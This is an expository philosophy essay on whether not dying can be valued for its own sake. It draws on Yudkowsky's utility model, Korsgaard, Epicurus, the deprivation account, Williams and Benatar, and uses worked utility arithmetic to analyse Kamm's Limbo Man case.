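# Can avoiding death be a terminal value, and is there a fact about what anyone's terminal values are?

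## What does it mean to value something for its own sake?

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something an agent wants only for what it expects that thing to lead to. Money is the usual example of an instrumental value, because most people would lose interest in banknotes that bought nothing. Happiness is the usual example of a terminal value, since few people can say what they want it for.

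It is hard to tell whether a person values avoiding death for its own sake. She may want to finish a book, see her children grow up or eat well tomorrow, and she has to be alive for all of it. Nearly every aim gives her a reason to stay alive, so her wish to live might just be the sum of those reasons. It might also include a separate wish not to die that would remain if all the other reasons were gone. Philosophers disagree about whether that separate wish makes sense, and about what, if anything, would make it true that a particular person has it. It could be something in her brain, her choices or her considered judgement. Both disputes depend on what "for its own sake" means.

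### Where the terms come from

The older vocabulary of means and ends goes back at least to Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the idea by asking why it is good to help people in need. The answer is that it is good that they get what they need, which is good because it brings them pleasure. The next question is why pleasure is good. At some point the person answering has no further reason to give and has to reply that the thing "just is" good. Philosophers call that thing a final end and say that it has final value.

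The philosopher Monroe Beardsley denied that the chain must end, holding that all value derives from something else. Even if he was wrong about goodness, a person's wants can run in a circle. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, tentatively allows for a farmer who values himself partly for the sake of tending his fields, and values tending his fields partly because it feeds him. Someone who lives to work and works to live is in a similar position. If her reasons for living lead only to one another, tracing them will never reach a final one.

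In a survey set out in 1973, the social psychologist Milton Rokeach asked people to rank eighteen "terminal" and eighteen "instrumental" values as guiding principles in their lives. One version of the form, the *Rokeach Values Survey*, glosses terminal values as "End Values". His terminal values were desirable states of existence, such as wisdom, a comfortable life or a world at peace, and his instrumental values were ways of behaving, such as honesty and courage. Neither list includes staying alive. Rokeach's distinction differs from the one philosophers make, since many people care about honesty for its own sake, and many want a comfortable life for what it lets them do.

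Writers on artificial intelligence use "terminal" in the philosophers' sense. *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for research into the goals of AI systems, defines a terminal value as an ultimate goal, an end in itself. The entry lists survival among the likely terminal values of human beings. According to the entry, evolution favoured creatures that tried to survive because survivors left more descendants, but people do not generally have the spread of their genes as a goal, so this explanation of the wish to survive does not make survival a means for the person who has it. The entry adds that nobody knows whether human beings have terminal values that are clearly distinct from their instrumental ones.

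### A decision-maker with four parts

Everyday speech hides the difference between means and ends. "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin" use the same verb. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, pulled the two apart by describing a decision-maker simple enough that nobody could confuse them. It has four parts:

- a list of outcomes: the sister lives, or the sister dies;
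- a list of actions: give her penicillin, or do not;
- a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the agent wants it: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome under each action: she lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin, and 0.3 if she does not.

The agent scores each action by its expected utility. It multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

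EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Giving penicillin scores 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Withholding it scores 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3. The agent gives the penicillin because that scores higher.

This agent's terminal values are contained entirely in its utility function. It values penicillin only because of the probabilities it assigns to the drug's effects. If it came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would try to keep the drug away from the sister, even though its utility function would not have changed. With the utilities held fixed, a change of factual belief can reverse an instrumental value but cannot change a terminal one.

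The separation also exposes a mistake in a familiar argument that everyone is selfish. A philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son really wants the pleasant belief that he is doing well. When someone objects that mothers have died pushing their sons out of the way of trucks, the philosopher answers that such a mother must still have valued that choice above the others. This answer switches from the utilities of outcomes to the expected utility of an action. Any agent of this kind takes the action with the highest expected utility, so we can't infer from that alone which outcomes it values. An agent can represent "my son is alive" in its head and aim for him to be alive, without aiming at the representation. Likewise, a person who wants to go on existing doesn't get what she wants from a comforting false belief that she will.

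Strictly speaking, this agent has no instrumental values, because its actions lead directly to outcomes, with no intermediate events for it to want. It can have instrumental values once we add those events and the causal links between them, such as the drug killing the bacteria, which brings down the fever, so that the sister recovers. If an intermediate event B reliably leads to a wanted event C, however B comes about, the agent can plan in stages. It looks for a B that leads to C, and then for an action that leads to B. B then has instrumental value. Yudkowsky regards this as a shortcut in the calculation, which the agent should drop wherever the link between B and C fails. For example, someone who wants to drive to the supermarket wants to get into her car, but not by ripping off the door with a steam shovel.

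Instrumental values come entirely from what they lead to, so they should not be added together. According to a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and decision-making, anyone who sums them risks counting the same good more than once. If the sister's recovery is worth 1, and someone also credits 1 to the death of the bacteria and 1 to the injection, the total is 3 although only one good thing has happened. If a woman counts every good thing that next year would bring her, then adds a further amount for being alive during it, either she has counted something twice or she values being alive for its own sake.

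### Outweighed is not the same as instrumental

Before introducing his formal model, Yudkowsky first defined instrumental values as desirable strictly on condition of their consequences, and terminal values as desirable without any such condition. He saw at once that this fails. If saving his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he writes, he would weep, but he would not give her the penicillin. Under this definition, her life was only of instrumental value to him, since he wanted it on condition that it had no such consequence. That is plainly wrong, because his reason for trying to save her was not that he thought the Earth would survive.

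The formal model avoids this difficulty because each outcome is a complete package. "She recovers and a black hole destroys the Earth" is one outcome, and "she dies and the Earth survives" is another. Suppose her recovery is worth 1 and the Earth's survival is worth 1,000. The first package is then worth 1 and the second 1,000, so the agent lets her die. Her recovery still adds 1 to every package that contains it. In this model, an agent values something terminally if it has its own term in the agent's utility function, however small.

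So a person can value something for its own sake and still give it up for something they value more. The mother in front of the truck may have had a terminal wish to live and a stronger wish for her son to live.

### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Philosophers often write "intrinsic value" when they mean final value, and contrast it with instrumental value. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that this habit conflates two distinctions. The distinction between final and instrumental value is about whether people value a thing as an end or as a means. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value is about whether a thing's goodness comes from itself or from another source.

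Something can have final value, meaning value for its own sake, without having intrinsic value, which depends only on its internal properties. Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which its owner may prize for its own sake, though only because of the part that such a pan plays in her life. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen is special because of its history, not its internal properties, yet a museum does not keep it to write with. Such examples support the claim in *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) that some final values are not intrinsic. Critics such as Michael Zimmerman are not persuaded that people value such objects for their own sakes at all.

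The useful part of Korsgaard's point still applies to the wish to live, despite that dispute. A wish can have conditions attached and still be terminal. Someone may want to go on living only as long as she is conscious, or only as long as she is not in agony. This doesn't imply that she wants life as a means to consciousness or comfort. Kant's view of happiness is similar. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, explains that for Kant happiness has value only when accompanied by a good will, even though people always want it for its own sake.

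Langton also found a gap in Korsgaard's scheme. Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. He does not value the ring as an end, but he does not value it for its effects either, so it is not a means. Tenen adds that a thing can be valued as a part, as when a baker values a cup of sugar for the sake of the cake it will belong to. Similarly, someone might want to be alive because being alive is part of a good life, not because it causes one. On Tenen's account, that is still valuing life for the sake of something else. He proposes that a person values a thing for the sake of something else when she wants it to contribute to that other thing, as a cause or as a part, and is disposed to treat that want as a reason for acting or feeling. Valuing a thing for its own sake also involves wanting to protect or promote it, or seeing reason to, but not so that it contributes to anything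 else.

He reached that account after rejecting several simpler tests, including strong emotion and irreplaceability. People can feel strongly about things they don't value for their own sake. A man whose newly repaired car breaks down will slam the bonnet and scowl at it, even if there is a second car in the drive. Such things can also be irreplaceable. When Candace loses a ring that her partner inherited, no other ring will do, though she cares about it only for her partner's sake. So a person's horror of death, or her conviction that nothing could make up for it, doesn't settle whether she values avoiding death for its own sake.

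The discussion so far concerns what people value, which is different from what is valuable. Langton gives three examples of the difference. A miser values money for its own sake, although money is only good for what it buys. A child values a tattered teddy bear that has no value. Penicillin was useful for thousands of years before anyone valued it. On one common analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces through several philosophers, to call a thing valuable is to say that it is fitting to value it. The philosopher William Frankena made a claim of this kind when he put life first on his long list of things good in themselves. The deprivation account, the view that death is bad for a person because it takes away good life that she would have had, is another. Neither claim is about what any particular person wants. Proving that it is foolish to want life for its own sake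 would not show that nobody does, since misers exist even though it is foolish to value money that way.

### Three things that "avoiding death" can name

A person who says she wants to avoid death may want to avoid the experience of dying, such as the pain, the fear, and the last weeks in a hospital bed. If that is all she minds, the prospect of dying in her sleep without noticing would not trouble her much. She may instead want to stay biologically alive, or she may want to avoid annihilation, the permanent end of her conscious existence.

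According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, revised 2026), a biologically living thing has the capacity to sustain itself through the activities of its own parts, which take in new material and shed old, and to die is to lose that capacity. "Death" can refer to the event of losing it or the condition of having lost it. Because the loss can be gradual, people also speak of a process of dying.

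Whether the end of biological life is also the end of the person depends on what a person is. Animalists hold that we are human animals. Others hold that we are minds, or that we are creatures capable of self-awareness who last only as long as certain psychological features do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2019 version of the same entry gives cases where these views diverge. When the cerebrum dies but the brainstem survives, the human animal lives on in a vegetative state after the mind has gone. If surgeons could keep a brain alive after the rest of the body was destroyed, the mind might outlast the animal. Severe dementia can destroy most of someone's psychological features but leave a mind. People who believe in an afterlife expect to die without ceasing to exist.

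Philosophers sometimes use "annihilation" more broadly, to mean ceasing to exist in any form. Fred Feldman argues that people can survive their deaths in that sense, as corpses, and on this view good embalming would let a person exist indefinitely. The narrower sense, the permanent end of conscious existence, is what makes avoiding death a hard case for terminal value. Dread of the event itself is easy to explain, since dying often hurts, and a living body with no prospect of consciousness seems to give its owner very little to want.

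### Unknown and indeterminate

A question can be unanswered in two ways. One is that the answer exists but is unknown. If a climber disappears on a mountain, for example, her family does not know whether she is dead, but either she is or she is not, and a search party might find out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary machine that separates a person into atoms, stores them, and later puts them back exactly as they were. People could agree on every detail of what happened and still disagree about whether she was dead while in storage, because the ordinary use of "death" does not settle whether a temporary end of life counts. An earlier version of the entry called the matter "somewhat indeterminate". The current version refines the definition so that she was dead until she regained the capacity for life. The answer changed because the author chose a sharper definition,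 not because anyone discovered anything.

When people doubt whether they hold a terminal value, they may be unsure of a fact about themselves, or there may be no such fact. Yudkowsky writes that we do not know what our own values are, and he treats them as something a patient search could uncover. The caveat on the Alignment Forum leaves room for the other possibility. If human beings have no terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones, then there may be no fact about a woman that settles whether she wants to live for its own sake.

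## Can not dying be valued for its own sake?

If nobody could want to avoid death for its own sake, there would be no point in asking whether a particular woman does. Several well-known arguments seem to rule this out. Epicurus held that death is nothing to us. Many philosophers today hold that death is bad only because of the good life it takes away. Others point out that hardly anyone would choose a permanent coma or endless agony over death, or that people want to survive only because of natural selection. Such an argument might show that people are wrong to want survival for its own sake or that they cannot want it that way, and it takes some care to see which.

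### Epicurus

Epicurus (341–270 BC) told his correspondent Menoeceus to get used to the thought that death is nothing to us, since "when death is present, then we are not". He left out several steps. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Only pleasant experiences are good for a person in themselves, and only painful experiences are bad for her in themselves.
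2. Being dead is not an experience, so it is not bad for her in itself.
3. Anything else is bad for her only if it makes her have something that is bad in itself.
4. Being dead does not make her have any experiences, because she no longer exists.
5. So being dead is not bad for her, either in itself or through its effects, and there is no other way for it to be bad for her.

The argument does not cover dying, which can be very painful. Critics also reject steps 1 and 3. Many philosophers think, contrary to step 1, that it is good for a person to get what she wants, whether or not she notices. A father who wants his daughter to be happy gets what he wants if she is happy, even if she has moved away and he will never hear from her. Thomas Nagel's essay "Death" (1970) counters step 3 by pointing out that things can be good or bad for us because of what they prevent. An anaesthetic is good for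 a patient because it spares her pain, but sedating her just before a celebration is bad for her because she misses it.

Even if Epicurus was right that death is not bad for the person who dies, people can want to avoid things that are not bad for them. A collector may hate the thought of her heirs breaking up her collection, though by Epicurus's reasoning it will do her no harm. His argument can remove wants that rest on a mistake. A man who dreads death because he pictures himself lying alone in the dark should stop dreading it once he sees that he will not be there to feel lonely. But a woman who wants her conscious life not to end has made no such mistake. She agrees with Epicurus that she will feel nothing, and that is what she wants to avoid. McMahan gives a similar reply in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988). He writes that our future non-existence is "precisely what we object to",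 although he adds that we object because we might otherwise be enjoying life.

McMahan also argues that a follower of Epicurus can still think it good to go on living. Epicurus seems to rely on the principle that a person can suffer a misfortune only if she exists when it happens. That principle allows someone who survives to have good fortune. If you might have died five years ago, and your life since then has been worth living, you existed to benefit from it. An Epicurean could answer that something is good for a person only if the alternative would have been worse for her. McMahan accepts this for ordinary choices, where she exists either way, but sees no reason to extend it to cases where she exists in only one of the outcomes.

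He eventually rejects the principle about existence too. In his example, a man is on a remote island when his life's work collapses at home on Friday. A shark kills him on Sunday, and the news reaches the island on Monday. If the collapse was a misfortune for him, it is hard to believe that it would not have been one had it happened just after his death.

It is also hard to argue from Epicurus's conclusion that death is not bad for the person who dies to a limit on what people can want. If it is bad for a person to have her desires thwarted, and she wants for its own sake not to die, then death is bad for her because she wants to avoid it. To show otherwise, one would first have to show that she has no such desire, or that thwarting a desire is not bad for her if she never feels the frustration.

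### Death as the loss of good life

Nagel's point about prevention is the basis of the deprivation account, which is now the most popular answer to Epicurus. Garcia and Braun (2022), in *Reconciling the Deprivation Account with the Final Badness of Death*, describe the calculation that Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley use:

value of her death = (intrinsic value in her actual life) − (intrinsic value in the life she would have had if she had not died then)

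The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have had 25 good years and five bad ones. If a good year is worth 10 and a bad one −10, she has lost 250 − 50 = 200, so her death has a value of −200. If she would instead have had 25 bad years and five good ones, her death has a value of +200 and was good for her.

If death is bad only because of the years it removes, then survival seems to be good only as a means to what those years contain. But this is a conclusion about the value of survival, and someone could accept every figure in Hilda's case and still want not to die, in addition to wanting the 200.

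The account does not depend on the word "only" either. Garcia and Braun allow that death may be bad for other reasons too. Nagel thought that experience is valuable in itself, whether or not it is pleasant. He wrote that life can be worth living even when its bad elements outweigh the good ones, because experience itself adds positive weight. On that view, every conscious year contains at least one good thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that a patient would rather be unconscious than feel the surgeon's knife, so the value of experience cannot always make up for what is bad in it. That seems right, but it only limits how much experience is worth.

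Rubio (2021), in *Death's Shadow Lightened*, argues that the deprivation account does not fit the way people treat death. He imagines two disasters that cause the same total loss of good. In one, an epidemic kills everyone in a remote village, where life was middling, and leaves nobody to mourn them. In the other, hackers take a dating site offline for a day, so that many people miss out on happy relationships and never find anyone else. If we could prevent only one, he thinks we would plainly choose to save the village. He also compares death with pain, which people avoid for its own sake. People go through painful surgery to gain a few years, and it is hard to pay anyone to die unless the money goes to somebody else. He concludes that we behave "as if death itself is bad".

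These observations are weaker evidence of a terminal value than they seem. The village comparison is about which disaster an outsider should prevent, not what any villager wanted for herself. The comparison with pain is weak because someone who valued survival only as a means would behave the same way. She would accept surgery because it could give her more years with good things in them, and she would turn down the money because she couldn't spend it after she died.

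### Comas and happiness

A hedonist might claim that people ultimately want only happiness. She would argue that few people see any reason to prefer a permanent coma to death, so they must value life for the experiences it allows. On her view, they value those experiences for the happiness they bring, and survival only as a means to it.

The coma is a bad test because a person who will never be conscious again has already been annihilated in the sense at issue here. Her lack of interest in being kept alive in a permanent coma shows that she does not terminally value a beating heart, but she may still terminally value her continued conscious existence.

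The step from experience to happiness is no better. A mother who helps her son may not be doing it to gain a pleasant belief about him, and the father in the earlier example can want his daughter to be happy after he dies, when her happiness will give him no pleasure. If some desires don't ultimately aim at the person's own happiness, the hedonist needs a separate reason to think that the desire to survive does.

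An opponent could instead say that people want consciousness, rather than happiness, for its own sake, and want survival because consciousness requires it. This is harder to answer, because annihilation is the permanent end of consciousness. But the two wishes can lead to different preferences. If the total amount of experience is the same, someone who wants not to be annihilated would rather it ended later, while someone who only wants as much experience as possible has no reason to care when it ends.

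### Preferring death to agony

People can value survival for its own sake and still prefer death to endless agony, as most say they do, because a terminal value can be outweighed. The sister's life, for example, was outweighed by the survival of the Earth. The objection that no amount of pain should make them give up something they value for its own sake overlooks this.

Suppose a woman assigns utility c to what a year of her life contains, and utility k to surviving that year, apart from its contents. The year is then worth c + k to her. Dying at the start of it is worth 0, so she wants to live through the year if c + k is more than 0. The table compares three women. Anna wants life only for what it contains, so her k is 0. Beth's k is 10. Clara's k is 10 on condition that she is not in agony.

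| Contents of the year | c | Anna | Beth | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Slightly bad | −5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agony | −80 | −80 | −70 | −80 |

All three would rather die than live through the year of agony, so that preference does not show which of them has a terminal wish to live. They differ only over the slightly bad year, which Anna would rather die than live through, while Beth and Clara would rather live. Making the agony last for ever changes nothing, since each extra year subtracts another 70 for Beth.

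Beth still wishes to survive during the year of agony, but the pain outweighs that wish. Clara's wish does not apply in that year. Neither woman wants survival as a means to something else. Clara does not want to live in order to be free of agony, because death would free her from it just as well.

### What natural selection explains

The claim that people want survival only as a means of spreading their genes confuses what caused the desire with what the person wants. Natural selection may have given people a taste for sweet things because sugar supplies energy, but someone who drinks a diet cola wants the sweetness without the energy. If a woman wanted to survive only to spread her genes, her wish to live should fade once she could no longer have children and had no relatives to help. Her wish can continue because spreading her genes was never her reason for wanting to live.

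The evolutionary story does not show that anyone has a terminal wish to live, either. Hunger, pain, a fear of heights and an attachment to one's children would have kept our ancestors alive most of the time without any general wish not to die. A tendency to overrate one's own life, which the philosopher David Benatar believes people have, would also have helped. *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* (Leak, 2026) reports that Benatar attributes this tendency to psychological biases that discourage suicide and favour reproduction. Someone with such a bias would want to live for the sake of good things that she overestimates, so her wish to survive would be instrumental.

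How we came to want survival may matter to a different question, whether survival is worth wanting. If natural selection would have made us want to survive either way, our wanting it is poor evidence that it is worth wanting.

### Hume, the Stoics and Spinoza

The simplest argument that survival can be a terminal value comes from David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that a desire is contrary to reason only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that will not work. In his view, even a person who would rather see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger has not gone against reason. On this account, reason does not rule out any terminal value, so if someone can want revenge or symmetry for its own sake, she can also want not to die for its own sake. The argument gives no reason to believe that people actually have this desire.

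According to Diogenes Laertius, who wrote lives of the ancient philosophers, the Stoics taught that an animal's first impulse, from birth, is to preserve itself, and that pleasure comes later as a by-product. They meant this as an answer to the Epicureans, who thought that newborn creatures seek pleasure. Yet the Stoics also denied that life is a good. They thought that only virtue is good, and that life, like health and wealth, is natural to prefer but does not make anyone better off in the way that matters. They could therefore agree with Epicurus that death is no evil and still hold that self-preservation is the first thing any creature wants.

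In his *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza made the stronger claim that each thing strives, as far as it can, to go on existing, and that nobody strives to preserve himself for the sake of anything else. That is close to saying that survival is a terminal value for everyone. Because his claim allows no exceptions, Spinoza had to attribute suicide to outside causes that overpower the person. This is a strained description of someone who has thought about her illness for months and decided that she would rather die before it runs its course.

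### Annihilation apart from deprivation

In *The Human Predicament* (2017), Benatar proposes that death is bad because it annihilates the person who dies, as well as because of any good it deprives them of. He is best known for arguing that it is better never to have been born, and he thinks that even the best human lives are very poor. If he is right, death usually takes away more bad than good, so the deprivation account alone gives people little reason to avoid it.

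One of Benatar's arguments starts from a venerated painting that has decayed beyond repair. Destroying it may be better than leaving it as it is, but we would still regret its destruction. Benatar thinks the same can be true of a person whose life has become unbearable. Death may be better for her than living on, but her annihilation is still regrettable. He also observes that we mourn when a hopelessly ill person dies after long suffering, even if we believe the death was a relief. He takes this as a sign that annihilation is bad in its own right.

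Leak finds these arguments weak. He suggests that a person may be less like a venerated painting than like a statue of Stalin, at least for someone who thinks it better that people had never existed. He also suggests that mourners may be grieving over their own loss. Both replies are fair but incomplete. The regret and the grief belong to onlookers, so even if Benatar interprets them correctly, they do not show what the dead person wanted.

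The most natural explanation of why annihilation is bad is that the person loses herself, including her memories, values, beliefs and hopes. Leak answers that this loss is a deprivation. Some versions of the deprivation account already include the loss of perception, desire, activity and thought. So on this interpretation, annihilation is bad only because it deprives her, and Benatar has not found a second reason to avoid death.

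But leaving something out of one's life is not obviously the same as ending that life, and Leak does not claim that avoiding death always amounts to avoiding the loss of some good. He considers Limbo Man, Frances Kamm's imaginary man who would enter a long coma merely to postpone his end, and grants that such a man might be avoiding annihilation itself rather than the loss of any good. He sets the case aside, saying that avoiding annihilation is "merely a preference", which does not make one outcome more valuable than another, and that a slightly better life would be the more prudent choice anyway.

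This has some force as a reply to Benatar, who needs annihilation to be bad, but none as an objection to the idea that people can terminally value not dying. If Limbo Man prefers to put off annihilation, and not for the sake of anything else, then he values avoiding it for its own sake, so anyone who grants that he has this preference grants that he has the terminal value. If he ought to give up the delay for a slightly better life, that would at most mean that his k should be small.

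### Bad for its own sake because of what it takes away

Garcia and Braun accept the deprivation account but deny that it makes death only instrumentally bad. They rely on Korsgaard's point that a thing can have value for its own sake because of its relations to other things, as Lincoln's pen does. They argue that death can deserve hatred for its own sake because it deprives us of good things.

They support this by looking at how people feel. Most people value winning the lottery for the experiences the money will buy, but value falling in love for its own sake. Garcia and Braun think attitudes to death are more like attitudes to love, and they report that their own are not purely instrumental. They also argue that something's effects can be important enough to change how we should regard it. Paper clips and culinary skill are both useful, but cooking is so central to human life that it is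 fitting to prize the skill itself. Similarly, a cancelled baseball match and a death both deprive people of good things, but death takes away so much that it is fitting to treat it as more than a cause of losses.

One objection is that people do hate death in this way but should not. Garcia and Braun reply that they see no grounds for calling the attitude irrational except the assumption that death is never bad, or that nothing can be bad for its own sake because of its relations to other things. Anyone who makes this objection also accepts that people have the attitude.

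Garcia and Braun defend a narrower wish not to die than Benatar does. For them, death is bad for its own sake only when it deprives the person of something good. If a person's coming year would contain nothing good, Benatar's argument would still give her a reason to mind missing it, because the year would postpone her annihilation, but Garcia and Braun's would not. The k in the table above measures Benatar's kind of wish, so a person with the attitude Garcia and Braun describe might have a k of 0 and still mind losing ten good years to death more than losing the same goods in some other way.

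Rubio raises two difficulties for any view on which death is bad for its own sake because of its relations to other things. The first is that some deaths are worse than others, though deaths do not vary in length or intensity as pains do. It seems worse to die at 20 than at 95, and Garcia and Braun can answer that the earlier death is worse because it takes away more. The second is that we mind the end of our lives and not the beginning, so the badness of death must depend partly on the direction of time. Some physicists and philosophers explain that direction by the low entropy, or high degree of order, of the early universe. It would follow that my death would not be bad for me if the universe had begun in greater disorder, which seems a poor explanation of why death is bad. Rubio admits that neither difficulty is conclusive on its own. Both are also difficulties in explaining why death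 is bad, and a person who simply wants not to die doesn't need to explain that.

Joseph Raz reaches a conclusion like Epicurus's without relying on hedonism. In *The value of staying alive*, Raz (2009) argues that human life "is not intrinsically and unconditionally valuable at all". Raz's *Respecting people* (2009) describes life as a precondition of whatever value its contents may have. On this view, being alive makes it possible for a life to contain good things but adds no further value to them.

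If that is correct, a person who gives weight to survival apart from what it makes possible is valuing something that has no value of its own. But Garcia and Braun could accept Raz's sentence as it stands, because they do not think that death is bad intrinsically or unconditionally. They think it is bad because of its relation to other things, and only when it deprives someone of something good. Even if Raz's sentence is true, someone could still want to live for its own sake, since she might be attached to life regardless of what it contains.

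### Williams's categorical desires

The philosopher Bernard Williams offered the most serious rival to a terminal wish to live, and it does not depend on any theory of value. He noticed that people can have strong reasons to live without having a desire to live. In an essay on the tedium of immortality (1973), he distinguished desires that depend on being alive from those that do not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman who wants to die may still want food and clothes for as long as she has to go on living. Those desires are conditional on her being alive, so they give her no reason to stay alive. In another, a father wants his daughter to have a good start in life whether or not he is there to see it. Williams called this kind of desire categorical. It gives the father a reason to live, because he can look after his daughter if he survives.

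The father's desire is about his daughter, and his survival is a means of helping her. If he could help her more by dying, the same desire would give him a reason to die. A person with many categorical desires might fight hard to live, and feel that death would be a catastrophe, without having a terminal wish to avoid it. Such desires are a good explanation of much of what people say and do about death, and anyone who claims to have a terminal wish to live has to show that they are not the whole explanation in her case.

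Williams thought that categorical desires give us our motive to keep living. He argued that if we lived long enough, we would lose them and have no motive to continue. Nagel and others reply that people could go on acquiring new interests. A person with a terminal wish to live would pose a different problem for Williams, because she would have a motive to continue even if she lost all her interests and gained no new ones. She might be very bored, but she wouldn't necessarily want to die.

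Her wish would also resist one of the traditional remedies for fear of death, which is to put a condition on every desire that death could frustrate. Instead of wanting her book to succeed, a writer wants it to succeed if she lives, so death can no longer frustrate the desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that the remedy defeats itself, because death would still prevent the writer from having and fulfilling further desires. A terminal wish not to die can't be made conditional in this way, because wishing not to die if one lives is wishing for nothing. Death could therefore frustrate the wish for as long as someone held it.

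### Which objections are about wanting?

Epicurus, Raz and defenders of the deprivation account are talking about what is valuable, and Leak and Rubio are too. Leak argues that annihilation is no worse than the deprivation it involves, and Rubio argues that no theory shows death to be harmful enough to justify our fear of it. If they are right, a terminal wish to live may be a mistake, like the miser's love of money.

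To conclude from this that nobody can have such a wish, one would need a further premise connecting wants to values. Some philosophers, following Aquinas, think that people can want only what they take to be good in some way. But people can take a thing to be good when it is not, so even if this premise is true and Epicurus is right, she could still have the wish unless he convinced her.

The hedonist's claim that people want everything for the sake of happiness is about what people can value. So are the arguments from comas, agony and natural selection when people use them to show that survival is never more than a means, but none of these three arguments shows that. Someone who refuses a permanent coma may still have a terminal wish to stay conscious, and someone who prefers death to agony may still have a terminal wish to survive that has limited weight or applies only under a certain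 condition. The origin of a wish does not settle what it is a wish for. Williams's point is also about wanting, but he offers another explanation of the wish to survive and does not prove that the wish can't be terminal. Whether his explanation is enough depends on the person, and on what she would choose if survival could no longer serve any of her other desires.

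## Which choices would show that someone values not dying for its own sake?

To test whether someone values not dying for its own sake, we would have to offer her a later death and nothing else that she wants. Such a choice almost never comes up in ordinary life, because living longer usually also means more meals, conversations and chances to finish things. In the first volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1993), the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a choice that comes close to this test.

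### Limbo Man

Kamm's character, Limbo Man, has a fixed amount of good life ahead of him. He can live it straight through and then die, or he can enter a long coma partway through, without ageing, and live the rest when he wakes. In the version Leak describes, his family, his friends and everything else that matters to him also stop for the length of the coma, so he misses nothing. Both futures contain the same experiences in the same order, but with the coma his last day comes much later. The coma does not annihilate him, because it does not permanently end his conscious existence.

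Limbo Man chooses the coma even though he gets the same amount of good life either way, so Kamm infers that he is trying to avoid something about death besides the loss of good life. Rebello (2019), in *Living in the Shadow of Death*, quotes her explanation that Limbo Man is "concerned with his not being all over". According to a review of *Almost Over* (2024), Kamm's later book on ageing and dying, she calls the matching view about why death is bad "Alloverism".

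Kamm adds that Limbo Man would have no interest in lengthening his life by lying in a coma for a century before his first experience. If he wanted to exist for as many years as possible, the early coma should appeal to him as much as the late one, but he wants his life to end later.

She infers from Limbo Man's choice that he wishes to put off annihilation, and from that wish that annihilation is bad. Critics have mostly attacked the second step. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw thinks Limbo Man is making a mistake, because it is better to have your last year now, in familiar circumstances, than many years later in a world you don't know. He then considers a case in which everything on Earth stops for a century, so that the last year is exactly the same whenever it comes. Nobody could detect the delay, and Belshaw sees no reason to want it.

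The first part of this reply changes the example by making the later year worse. The second part is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks Limbo Man chooses wisely. But if Limbo Man wants the delay for its own sake, he won't have a further reason to give, just as most people can't say what they want happiness for. Leak also concedes that Limbo Man has this wish when he calls it "merely a preference".

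Leak also suggests that the preference may come from terror of death, which would matter more here. If Limbo Man enters the coma to feel less afraid, he wants the delay as a means. Leak answers that the coma would not spare him any fear, since he is conscious for the same length of time in both futures. That is true in Kamm's example, where the experiences are identical. But a real person might feel calmer as soon as she agreed to the coma, knowing that her death had moved from ten years away to 110. That relief would be a benefit she could get only by choosing the coma.

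Refusing the coma is even harder to interpret. Rebello notes that people may refuse because they would miss time with those they love or because the coma would break the continuity of their lives. They may also doubt that life afterwards would be just as good. Kamm herself denies that it is rational to prefer the coma. She argues that anyone who cares about the good things in life should want them sooner, because "the good should be irresistible". A person could accept that argument and still have some wish to postpone death.

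Rebello also describes someone who thinks it makes no difference whether an inescapable misfortune comes early or late. She might hate the prospect of annihilation for its own sake and see no point in postponing it. Giving her Limbo Man's choice would not reveal this attitude, because both futures end in death. One would have to offer her a life that never ended.

### What the delay is worth

Whether or not Limbo Man is wise, we can ask how much he would give up for the delay. Suppose that he scores each future like this:

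U = G + kT

G is the amount of good life he has left, measured in good years. T is the number of years until his annihilation, and k is again the weight he gives to each year apart from its contents. In the earlier table a good year was worth 50 and Beth's k was 10, so her k would be 0.2 in these units.

Say he has ten good years left and the coma would last 100 years. If he lives straight through, G and T are both 10. If he takes the coma, G is still 10 but T is 110. If k is 0, both futures score 10 and he doesn't mind which he gets. If k is 0.01, the ordinary life scores 10 + 0.1 = 10.1 and the coma scores 10 + 1.1 = 11.1. The delay is then worth as much to him as one good year, so he would take the coma even if it made his waking years worse, as long as the total loss was less than one good year's worth.

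Kamm considers a variant in which the ordinary life has slightly more good in it than the life with the coma. Leak thinks that the prudent choice is then the ordinary life, and concludes that missing out on good things is worse than dying sooner. In the formula, which life scores higher depends on how much extra good the ordinary life contains. Suppose it contains an extra tenth of a good year, or about five weeks' worth. With a k of 0.01, the ordinary life scores 10.2 and the life with the coma scores 11.1. Limbo Man switches to the ordinary life only when the bonus is larger than 100 × k years. Someone who switches for five weeks' worth of good must have a k below 0.001, but it could be above 0. We can therefore measure a person's k by raising the bonus until she switches.

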